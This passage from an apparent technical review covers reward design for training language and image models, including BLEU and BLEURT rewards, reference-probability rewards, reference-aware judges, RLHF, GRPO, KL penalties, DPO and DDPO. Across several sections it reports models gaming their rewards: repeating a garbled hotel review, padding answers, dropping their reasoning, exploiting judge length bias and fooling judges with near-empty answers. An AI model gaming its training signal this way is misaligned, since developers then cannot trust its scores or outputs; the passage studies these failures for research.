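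For English to German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while the BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to output a garbled German hotel review that praised the hotel's location and staff and contained a word that doesn't exist. BLEURT scored this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation. The model output it for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a near copy for another 386.

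Like answer C in the three-answer example, the hotel review is a bad output that the base model seldom gives and the proxy overrates. The training corpus contained many hotel reviews, so the model already gave such sentences some probability. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT overrated them because its own training data came from similar corpora. Training on BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities as the score, instead led a German–English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

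BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English, and two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, caused none in any language pair, although training on them lowered BLEU. Training on BLEU did no damage, but it brought almost no further gain because the researchers had already used BLEU to choose the starting model. No fixed sentence can share many words with every reference, so no universal translation can score well on BLEU. A metric that agrees better with people on ordinary outputs can therefore be worse to train on.

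Two repairs worked. One gave the imitation loss 40% to 60% of the weight in the objective. The other averaged BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so an output had to score well on both metrics. Yan and colleagues measured the repetition by the entropy of the sentences that the model produced for the test set. The entropy was 6.58 bits after training on BLEURT alone, about the same as for 96 equally common sentences. With either average, it was 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences. Yan and colleagues judged each metric by the others, so they would have missed any flaw that all the metrics share.

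### BLEU as a reward for a chatbot

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU as a reward for open-ended requests in *BLEUBERI*. By 2023, few researchers would have expected this to work, because such requests have far more good answers than a sentence has good translations.

They began with 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A rule that always prefers the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. When the rule was to prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score, agreement was more than 72% with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 74.2% with references from five models. With references from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%. For a larger one, with 27 billion, the paper reports 75.6%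 in its introduction and 77.6% in its analysis, so BLEU with five references was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the Tülu 3 imitation data. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They sampled eight answers per prompt, each at most 512 tokens long, and went through the 5,000 prompts once, in 1,250 updates of four prompts each. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of BLEU, and imitation on the same 5,000 references.

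The three base models had not gone through their developers' instruction training. Llama-3.1-8B could barely handle a conversation, so it was first trained to imitate the references for all 50,000 prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the answers on four benchmarks of general requests. The table gives the averages, with the developers' instruction-trained versions in the last column.

| Model | Start | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, 1,250 updates | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU | Developer's version |
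|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came within 2.4 points of training with the reward model on both Qwen models and scored slightly higher on Llama. Random rewards gave 35.3 on the larger Qwen model and only 25.8 on the smaller, which is below its starting point, so running GRPO alone doesn't explain the improvement. A fast implementation of BLEU also scores an answer up to 48 times as quickly as the 8-billion-parameter reward model, although it requires reference answers.

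The comparison with imitation is less favourable to BLEU. With one pass over the data, BLEU beats imitation on both Qwen models and loses on Llama, but imitation makes only about 156 updates in that pass, an eighth as many as GRPO. When Chang and colleagues let imitation run for 1,250 updates, it overtook BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller, and practically tied on Llama. GRPO still uses more computation, because it has to generate 32 answers for every update, while imitation only reads references. Chang and colleagues say that no strictly fair comparison exists. Still, for a developer who already has the references, these results suggest that longer imitation is at least as good as reinforcement learning on BLEU and probably needs less computation.

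### Style, creativity and facts

The reward for resembling one reference did not hurt performance most on the creative tasks of WildBench, one of the four benchmarks, although it might be expected to hurt creative writing most.

| Model | Start | Imitation, one pass | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2 | 54.1 | 61.5 | 58.4 |
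| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.4 |

The methods rank in the same order as in the overall averages, and imitation is again at a disadvantage because its training run was short. The benchmark rates one answer to each prompt, so these scores measure how good a story is, but not whether the model would write much the same story every time.

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which answer came from the version trained on BLEU and which from the version trained on the reward model. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, with ties included in both figures. The second co-author preferred the other answer in the remaining 47.5%, which would be more often than they preferred the BLEU answer if more than 5% of their judgements were ties. Where both expressed a preference,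 their agreement was only fair. The test supports the claim that the two versions are close, but it is too small to show that they are equal.

BLEU did better on facts. Chang and colleagues used an automatic method that extracts claims from an answer, checks them against web searches, and combines the share of supported claims with their number. On long factual questions, the BLEU-trained model scored 89.0, the reward-model version 87.0, and one-pass imitation 81.6. On history questions, the scores were 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4, in the same order. On short questions about current facts, the BLEU and reward-model versions nearly tied at about 60, while imitation scored 45. A plausible reason is that names, dates and figures have few synonyms, so an answer that gets them right shares more n-grams with a correct reference. In the drug example, by contrast, the difference was a "not", which barely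 changes the BLEU score.

The researchers also looked for signs of reward gaming. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model opened 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references and so could hardly have raised the score. Training on the reward model produced a similar habit, with "Sure!" opening 71% of answers. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency in the base model. If so, a habit can spread without being rewarded, and checking only the metric would miss it.

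### Why BLEU worked this time

Chang and colleagues credit better references, stronger base models and better training algorithms. Their experiments only partly support the claim about references. They trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources. The original Tülu 3 references gave an average score of 45.3, and a set of five references per prompt gave 44.2. Single references from Claude gave 42.4, and those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far weaker model, gave 41.9. Across the five models that supplied references, the correlation between agreement with people and the result of training was 0.34, but five points are too few to conclude much from this.

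Only the references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, clearly failed. Training with them produced a score of 34.6, hardly better than no training. They averaged 670 tokens, but the trained model could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty probably applied to many answers regardless of quality. Apparently, references for training a model of this size need to be competent and of a suitable length, and further quality adds little.

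The models' starting points explain more. Google's team used GLEU to improve a translation model that imitation had already brought close to its best, whereas the Qwen base models often failed to answer the question at all. Asked for four headlines about renewable energy, the larger one produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. An answer that shares even a few phrases with a sensible reference is nearly always better than an output like that. BLEU can separate the two, even though it cannot reliably rank two good answers.

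Results with different prompts also suggest that BLEU is useful for moving a model from irrelevant answers to relevant ones, and useless or harmful after that. When trained on the 1,000 prompts where its BLEU scores were lowest, the base model went from 34.3 to 45.3. It reached 40.7 with random prompts and fell to 33.4 with prompts where its BLEU scores were already high, though these easier prompts may differ in other ways, such as asking for shorter answers. Llama, which had already imitated 50,000 references, gained only 3.1 points from BLEU, compared with 10.3 for the larger Qwen model. The Qwen models also ended up worse when imitation preceded GRPO.

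Short training may also have helped. The run on 1,000 prompts took about 250 updates and scored slightly higher than the run on 5,000, so most of the benefit came early. BLEURT's English–German score peaked only after 5,750 updates, when the translations were already worthless, but the two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and amounts of data per update. The Google team ran about 400,000 updates on GLEU for English to French without a collapse, although the training objective always included some imitation loss. Nobody has reported how a chatbot would behave after that much training on BLEU alone, and Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore training time.

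Later papers have adopted BLEU as a reward or tried to improve on it. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) uses BLEU to train models that answer questions about recordings, and also tries adding the reference to the group of sampled answers. The reference scores a perfect 1, so training pushes the model towards it, which adds a form of imitation to the reinforcement learning. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses BLEU as a baseline. Its own method rewards content and style separately, and discards training examples whose reference would score below 0.7 on both. This check would not work with BLEU, because even a poor reference matches itself perfectly.

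## Rewards that use a reference answer's probability, or show it to a judge

BLEU counts only the words an output shares with the reference, whereas a language model can take some account of meaning. Researchers have used language models to compare outputs with references in two ways. Some reward the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference after generating its own reasoning. Others show the reference to a second language model, which judges the policy's output.

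The first approach came from training reasoning models, which are usually rewarded when their final answer exactly matches the reference. That works for much of mathematics, but in law or medicine two correct answers may share few words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, therefore do not check the answer at all.

In VeriFree, the model generates reasoning z for a question x. A program then puts the reference answer a* where the model's answer would go and runs the network once over the whole text. As in teacher forcing, this gives the probability of each reference token, given the question, the reasoning and the preceding reference tokens. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable gets a higher reward, so training makes such reasoning more likely.

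VeriFree multiplies the token probabilities p₁ to pₙ. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes their mean. A third reward is the sum of their logarithms, which is the quantity that imitation maximises. The table gives all three rewards for a four-token reference in which only the third token's probability varies.

| Reward | Formula | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
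|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (VeriFree) | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ | 0.0073 | 0.036 | 0.66 |
| Mean (RLPR) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −4.9 | −3.3 | −0.42 |

One unlikely token brings the product of the token probabilities close to zero. Raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but adds only 0.01 to the mean. Yu and colleagues consider the product too sensitive, since a token may be unlikely only because the model expected a synonym.

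But the unlikely token may also be a word that reverses the meaning, such as "not". Suppose the reference is "The drug did not reduce deaths" and the model wrongly reasons that the drug works, so it gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and the other five words 0.9 each. The mean is 0.75. If the model instead reasons correctly but expects different wording, it might give "not" 0.9 and the other words 0.5 each. The mean is then 0.57, so the wrong reasoning gets a higher reward. The product of the probabilities ranks the two correctly, at 0.006 for the wrong reasoning and 0.028 for the correct reasoning.

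### How the product relates to exact matching

If the model would give the reference answer 30% of the time after some piece of reasoning, an exact-match reward is 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while the product is always 0.3. Both rewards have the same average and therefore the same objective, but the product removes the randomness from sampling an answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that updates using the product are never noisier than those using exact matching.

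The equivalence holds only if a single string counts as correct. In practice, one reference per question seems to be enough. On MMLU-Pro, a test that covers subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate language model to check the answers gave 47.0%.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its scores over seven tests. The average rose from 40.9 before training to 53.6 with their method, RLPR, which rewards the mean probability of the reference's tokens. It reached 52.6 with a rule-based checker, 52.0 with a trained checker and 49.4 with VeriFree, which uses the product of the probabilities. These results don't show that the mean is better than the product, because the two methods differ in other ways. For example, VeriFree learned only from references shorter than seven tokens,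 and RLPR dropped questions on which all attempts earned similar rewards.

### A comparison on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested the rewards under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers, Alpaca contains general requests, and NuminaProof contains proofs. One baseline was reinforcement learning with exact matching, and the other was imitation of the reference answers without reasoning. The table shows the Llama results on MATH and NuminaProof, with reasoning length in tokens.

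| Training | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled at T = 1 | MATH, perplexity | MATH, reasoning length | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Imitation of answers | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 5 | 3.04 | 5 |
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 | – | – |
| Product | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 | 3.05 | 9 |
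| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 | 3.04 | 9 |

With greedy decoding, the three probability rewards beat exact matching by up to four points in three of the four combinations of model and mathematics dataset, and roughly tied with it in the fourth. These runs used 32 attempts per question; with four, the ranking was mixed. Imitation scored only 14%, but it had only the final answers to copy, because the researchers had removed the worked solutions. The low score therefore shows how much these problems depend on written reasoning, not how well imitating good solutions would work.

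Piao and Park (2026) also found a log-probability reward at least as good as a right-or-wrong one in *GeneralThinker*. Training on the same data with either reward gave a score of 31.5% on mathematics and science. On general reasoning, the log-probability reward gave 36.4% and the right-or-wrong reward gave 34.6%.

The log-probability reward loses its advantage when the answers are sampled at T = 1. Suppose the model is almost certain of a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of 0.0001. Raising this to 0.01 adds only 0.0099 to a reward equal to the probability, but 4.6 to the log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, as the imitator did in the three-answer example. Greedy decoding usually returns the most likely answer anyway, but sampling sometimes draws a less likely one.

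On long answers, the models learned almost nothing about proofs from the product reward. At the starting perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so the rewards for good and bad reasoning are both practically zero and training cannot favor the good reasoning. The mean and the log-probability do not vanish, and both lowered the perplexity to the level imitation reached.

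They did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. The imitation-trained model's recorded length is 5 tokens, all formatting, so a length of 9 includes almost no reasoning. After log-probability training, the length was 5 to 17 tokens for both models on both long-answer datasets. On the mathematics problems, the length fell early in training and then recovered.

Perplexity was the only measure of success on the long answers, and imitation optimises it directly. Nobody graded the proofs, so the comparison doesn't show which method writes them better.

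### Imitation with a hidden reasoning step

The formula for the update explains why the log-probability reward can turn into imitation. If ∇ stands for the change in the network's weights that raises a quantity fastest, the average update is

E[log π(a* | x, z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z)]

where the average runs over the model's own reasoning z. The first term is REINFORCE applied to the reasoning, with the log-probability as its reward. The second is the update that imitation would make if the training data had the model's reasoning between the question and the reference. If the model stops reasoning, the first term disappears and only imitation is left.

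Even with reasoning, the reward is close to an imitation objective. True imitation, with the reasoning as a hidden step, would maximise the logarithm of the reference's average probability over all the reasoning the model might write. The reward is instead the average of the logarithms, which is never higher. If half of the model's reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and half gives it 0.1, the logarithm of the average is log 0.5 = −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20. A model that always gave the reference a probability of 0.35 would get a better reward, −1.05, despite the lower average probability. The log-probability reward therefore penalises reasoning with uneven results, and a model can avoid the penalty by skipping its reasoning. This may contribute to the collapse. A variant called JEPO, which averages the probabilities of several attempts before taking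 the logarithm, kept slightly more reasoning on the proofs (34 tokens for Llama instead of 9), but no more on general requests.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the early drop. Before training, longer reasoning went with a lower log-probability for the reference, so the first updates favoured short reasoning. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning both preserved the length but made the references less probable. When they first trained a model to predict references after its own reasoning, its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model only matched imitation. They note that earlier researchers beat imitation on long answers with JEPO after training for about ten times as long.

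Zhou and colleagues object to the second term in the formula. Suppose the correct answer is 6 apples and the model's reasoning ends with 7. The log-probability reward still pushes the model, at full weight, to answer 6 after that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning. VeriFree multiplies this term, too, by the reference answer's probability, so reasoning that makes the reference improbable has little influence. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, the full weight did not noticeably lower greedy accuracy, but checking only final answers would not reveal a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

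### What the policy can still exploit

When a reward depends on the probability of a fixed reference, the policy cannot raise its score by choosing an easier text to be scored on. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment without this safeguard, which added a bonus for the probability that the base model gave to the policy's own response. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

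The policy can still choose its reasoning freely, and the reward does not depend on whether that reasoning is valid. A lucky guess followed by the right answer can receive as much reward as a sound derivation. Under the mean reward, reasoning that only hints at the reference's style and format can receive some reward, because it makes many ordinary words more probable. The policy also computes its own reward, so the reward can rise during training because the policy assigns higher probability to these particular references, even if its reasoning has not improved.

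Some designs guard against padding. *OPERA* (2026) counts the steps that contain a self-reflective phrase and raise the reference's log-probability. It ignores the size of each increase, so the policy cannot gain from chance fluctuations. Each further step also adds less to the reward than the last. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the NOVER method gives a bonus for shorter reasoning only if the reasoning also makes the reference easier to predict.

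### Judges that see the reference

A judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, which neither BLEU nor exact matching can do reliably. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time when given a reference from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and detailed instructions on how to use it.

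The instructions mattered a great deal. An older prompt with little guidance reached only 74.0% with the same references, and 73.3% when the judge wrote its own. A judge told to pick the answer more similar to the reference reached 77.7%, so most of the benefit came from resemblance.

A judge's own attempt can help far more on questions with a right answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference measures how plausible an answer looks, and that training therefore produces plausible but wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, its rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

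Shi and colleagues also used such judges for training. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters first imitated references from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Each then judged pairs of its own answers with the reference in view, and learned from its verdicts by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. On two benchmarks of general requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, this scored an average of 20.2 and 17.1 points higher than imitation alone, according to the abstract (the introduction gives slightly smaller figures). It scored 5.3 and 3.6 points higher than the same procedure without references. Roughly three quarters of the improvement over imitation therefore came from judging and preference training, and the rest from showing the judge the reference. Language models also score these benchmarks, so any bias they share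 with the judge would inflate the results.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for emotional support, where no answer is simply correct, and rewarded it for responses that a judge rated above a reference. This raises the quality the policy can reach, because it earns nothing by only matching the reference. It also lets the policy earn reward through whatever the judge overrates.

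Their test of the reference used WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they had fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse responses. In one version, the reward was WorldPM's score for the response. In the other, it was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the response was better than a fixed, high-quality reference. Without the reference, reward gaming began after about 3,000 samples, when the reward rose quickly and responses became much longer. With the reference, gaming began after about 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly.

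The reference delayed the gaming but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaming to WorldPM's bias towards long responses, which it learned because the better responses in its training data were usually longer. A reference does not remove that bias, because a long enough response can still beat the reference.

Turning the probability into a simple win or loss delayed the gaming further, probably because a response that has already won gets no more reward for extra length. Zhang and colleagues also trained the chatbot with their own judge, which wrote out its reasoning before comparing the response with a reference, and saw no such jump in length. That judge had been less accurate than WorldPM on their test set (93.3% against 98.0%), so accuracy on ordinary responses again did not predict which signal would remain reliable during training. The run also rewarded the chatbot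 for sounding human, and the judge differed from WorldPM in several ways, so the reference alone cannot explain the result.

Judges can fail even when they only have to check an answer against a reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accepted answers with almost no content, and that in one training run the policy had collapsed into producing such answers. Like BLEURT, these judges stayed fixed while the policy learned to exploit their mistakes, whereas some imitation methods keep retraining a critic on the policy's latest outputs.

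## Reinforcement learning on learned and hand-made rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people to judge which of two outputs is better, so nobody has to supply a reference answer. Judging is often easier than writing a good output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. A model trained by imitation writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.

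### From comparisons to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95% of the time.

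The reward model often starts as a copy of the imitation-trained language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. This is the cross-entropy loss again, applied to a choice between two answers. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.5 and the other 1.5, it assigns the human choice a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. The gradient with respect to each score then has magnitude 0.73, and the update pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. If the preferred answer already led by 3, the magnitude would be only 0.05.

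Because only differences between scores count, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The model also can't represent differences in taste between people. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B, the best fit scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The fit would be the same if everyone agreed that A was slightly better but chose B by mistake 40% of the time.

### The policy gradient

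The policy's average reward can't be differentiated in the ordinary way, because choosing a token is a discrete step. The policy gradient gets around this:

∇J = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

J is the average reward, and the average on the right runs over prompts and the policy's own outputs. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which imitation would move the weights if y were a reference, and the reward sets how far to move them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, writes imitation and reinforcement learning as one formula with different settings. Imitation uses outputs from a fixed collection and gives each a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning uses the policy's own outputs and derives each weight from the reward.

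If every score is positive, every sampled output gets a push upwards, and the good ones gain only because their push is larger. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the average update unchanged but makes it much less noisy, and outputs below the baseline now get a push downwards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict the baseline. GRPO instead uses the group's average score as the baseline, and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

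Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The table compares this group with four others.

| Scores of the four outputs | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
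| 0.515, 0.545, 0.555, 0.585 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second group's scores differ by only a tenth as much as the first group's, yet the advantages are identical. If differences that small are mostly noise in the reward model, GRPO amplifies the noise. The model learns nothing from a group in which every output fails or every output succeeds. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, since an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used a group size of 64.

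Every token in an output normally gets the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less probable along with the mistake. In *DeepSeekMath*, scoring each reasoning step separately worked better than scoring only the whole solution. GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. With a limit of 0.2, once a token in a good output has become 20% more probable than when the policy generated it, raising its probability further doesn't increase the training objective until the policy generates new samples.

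*DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate its own correct solutions, one using solutions sampled from the starting model and the other using solutions sampled from the current policy. The two methods worked about equally well early in training, but the second gave clearly better results later. GRPO, which also makes bad solutions less likely and weights each solution by its score, did better still.

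### The KL penalty and its optimum

With a KL penalty, the goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, and that term is best when π equals π*.

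The table works through the three-answer example, in which the proxy scores A and B at 0.7 and the bad answer C at 0.9.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| exp(r/β) at β = 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,097 | 8,103 |
| Base probability × exp(r/β) | 647 | 439 | 81 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 55.5% | 37.6% | 6.9% |
| Best policy at β = 0.02 | 0.27% | 0.18% | 99.55% |

Always answering C would give a KL divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, which is more than the 0.2 gain in reward. At β = 0.02 the penalty is only 0.09. C becomes more likely than A and B combined when β falls below about 0.044. Only the ratio of rewards to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β that is safe with one reward model may not be safe with another.

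The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, so a program has to estimate it from sampled answers. In early RLHF, developers subtracted β log(π/π₀) from each sampled answer's reward. GRPO instead adds π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π), computed for each token, to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that this quantity averages to the KL divergence but its gradient does not average to the KL divergence's gradient, so GRPO does not optimise the objective above.

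Their formula for the slope amounts to imitating the base model. After each prefix, it pulls the policy towards the base model's next-token probabilities as forward KL does, and forward KL only slightly penalizes outputs that the base model seldom produces. If the three answers were single tokens and the rewards were left unscaled, the best policy at β = 0.1 would give C a probability of 51% instead of 7%. When Shah and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, GRPO's version was stable, but subtracting the log ratio from the reward produced models that did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

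Some developers leave the penalty out when a rule checks the answers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025) do this, the latter to encourage exploration.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy π is the best one for the reward β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the human choices, so it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a learned reward but doesn't need a separate reward model.

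The values in the table above satisfy this relation. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives C 6.9 times its base probability and A 0.94 times, and 0.1 × log(6.9/0.94) is 0.2, the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer that the policy starts to produce during training.

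### Rewards from rules and ratings

A scorer can be a fixed rule instead of a model learned from comparisons. One example is the exact-match check on the final answer to a mathematics problem. For code, a program can run unit tests on the proposed function and reward the share that it passes. Researchers call such rewards *verifiable*, although unit tests verify only the cases they include.

Images have similar checks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, asked an image model for signs with particular wording and used the reward

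r = max(1 − Nₑ / N, 0)

where N is the number of characters requested and Nₑ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns the lettering in the image into the requested text. A sign that reads "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" needs one edit out of six characters, so it scores 0.83. For prompts that ask for a number of objects, a detector counts them, and the reward falls in proportion to the error. Three giraffes instead of four score 0.75, and so do five. Where the prompt also specifies a colour or position, the right count earns part of the reward and the right colour or position the rest. Neither formula has a term for how the picture looks.

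*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used four rewards. The first was an aesthetic score from a predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. The images with the highest ratings were mostly artworks. Two other rewards, used in separate runs, favored small files and large files, because captions rarely mention file size and so users can't control it through prompts. For the fourth, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described the picture, and BERTScore compared the description with the prompt, which served as the reference.

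### Denoising steps as actions

The policy gradient needs log π(y | x), but an image model, unlike a language model, has no practical way to compute the probability of a finished output. In denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), Black and colleagues therefore treat each denoising step as an action, much like a token. The network computes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds random noise of a fixed size. The probability of each step is then a simple bell curve, and the policy gradient becomes

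∇J = E[r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

where c is the prompt, x₀ the finished image, and xₜ the image with t steps still to go.

For example, the network might compute a mean of 0.50 for one pixel at one step, and the noise might move the pixel to 0.58. The update then moves the mean towards 0.58 if the finished image scores above the baseline, and away from 0.58 if it scores below. One step gives little evidence of why the image scored well, because thousands of other pixels and many other steps contributed. Over many images, though, the updates from random changes that did not affect the score tend to cancel out.

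Black and colleagues applied DDPO to Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts about animals. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards than a form of weighted imitation, in which the model learns to copy its own images, with more weight on those that scored well. Training on the aesthetic reward turned lifelike pictures into artistic drawings. Training for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained, while training for large files added fine noise and sharp edges. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a bug in the original code for the aesthetic reward, so the published scores for that task are unreliable.

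Flow models need one more change, because their usual sampler is deterministic. Once it has drawn the initial noise, the image is fixed, so the steps have no usable probabilities and little variation for reinforcement learning to work with. Liu and colleagues replace each step of size h with

x_next = x − [v + (σ² / 2t) ε̂] h + σ √h z

where v is the predicted direction from image to noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in x, and z is fresh noise. With σ = 0, this is the ordinary step. Otherwise, the sampler removes some extra noise and adds new noise in its place. In the limit of small steps, the amounts balance so that the distribution of images stays the same at every stage. Each step now has a bell-curve probability, and GRPO can compare a group of images made from the same prompt. The KL penalty also becomes easy to compute, as a weighted squared difference between the directions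 that the trained and base networks predict.

With little added noise, the images in a group were too similar and the reward rose slowly. Too much noise lowered image quality until the reward was zero and training failed. Generating training images in 10 steps instead of the full 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

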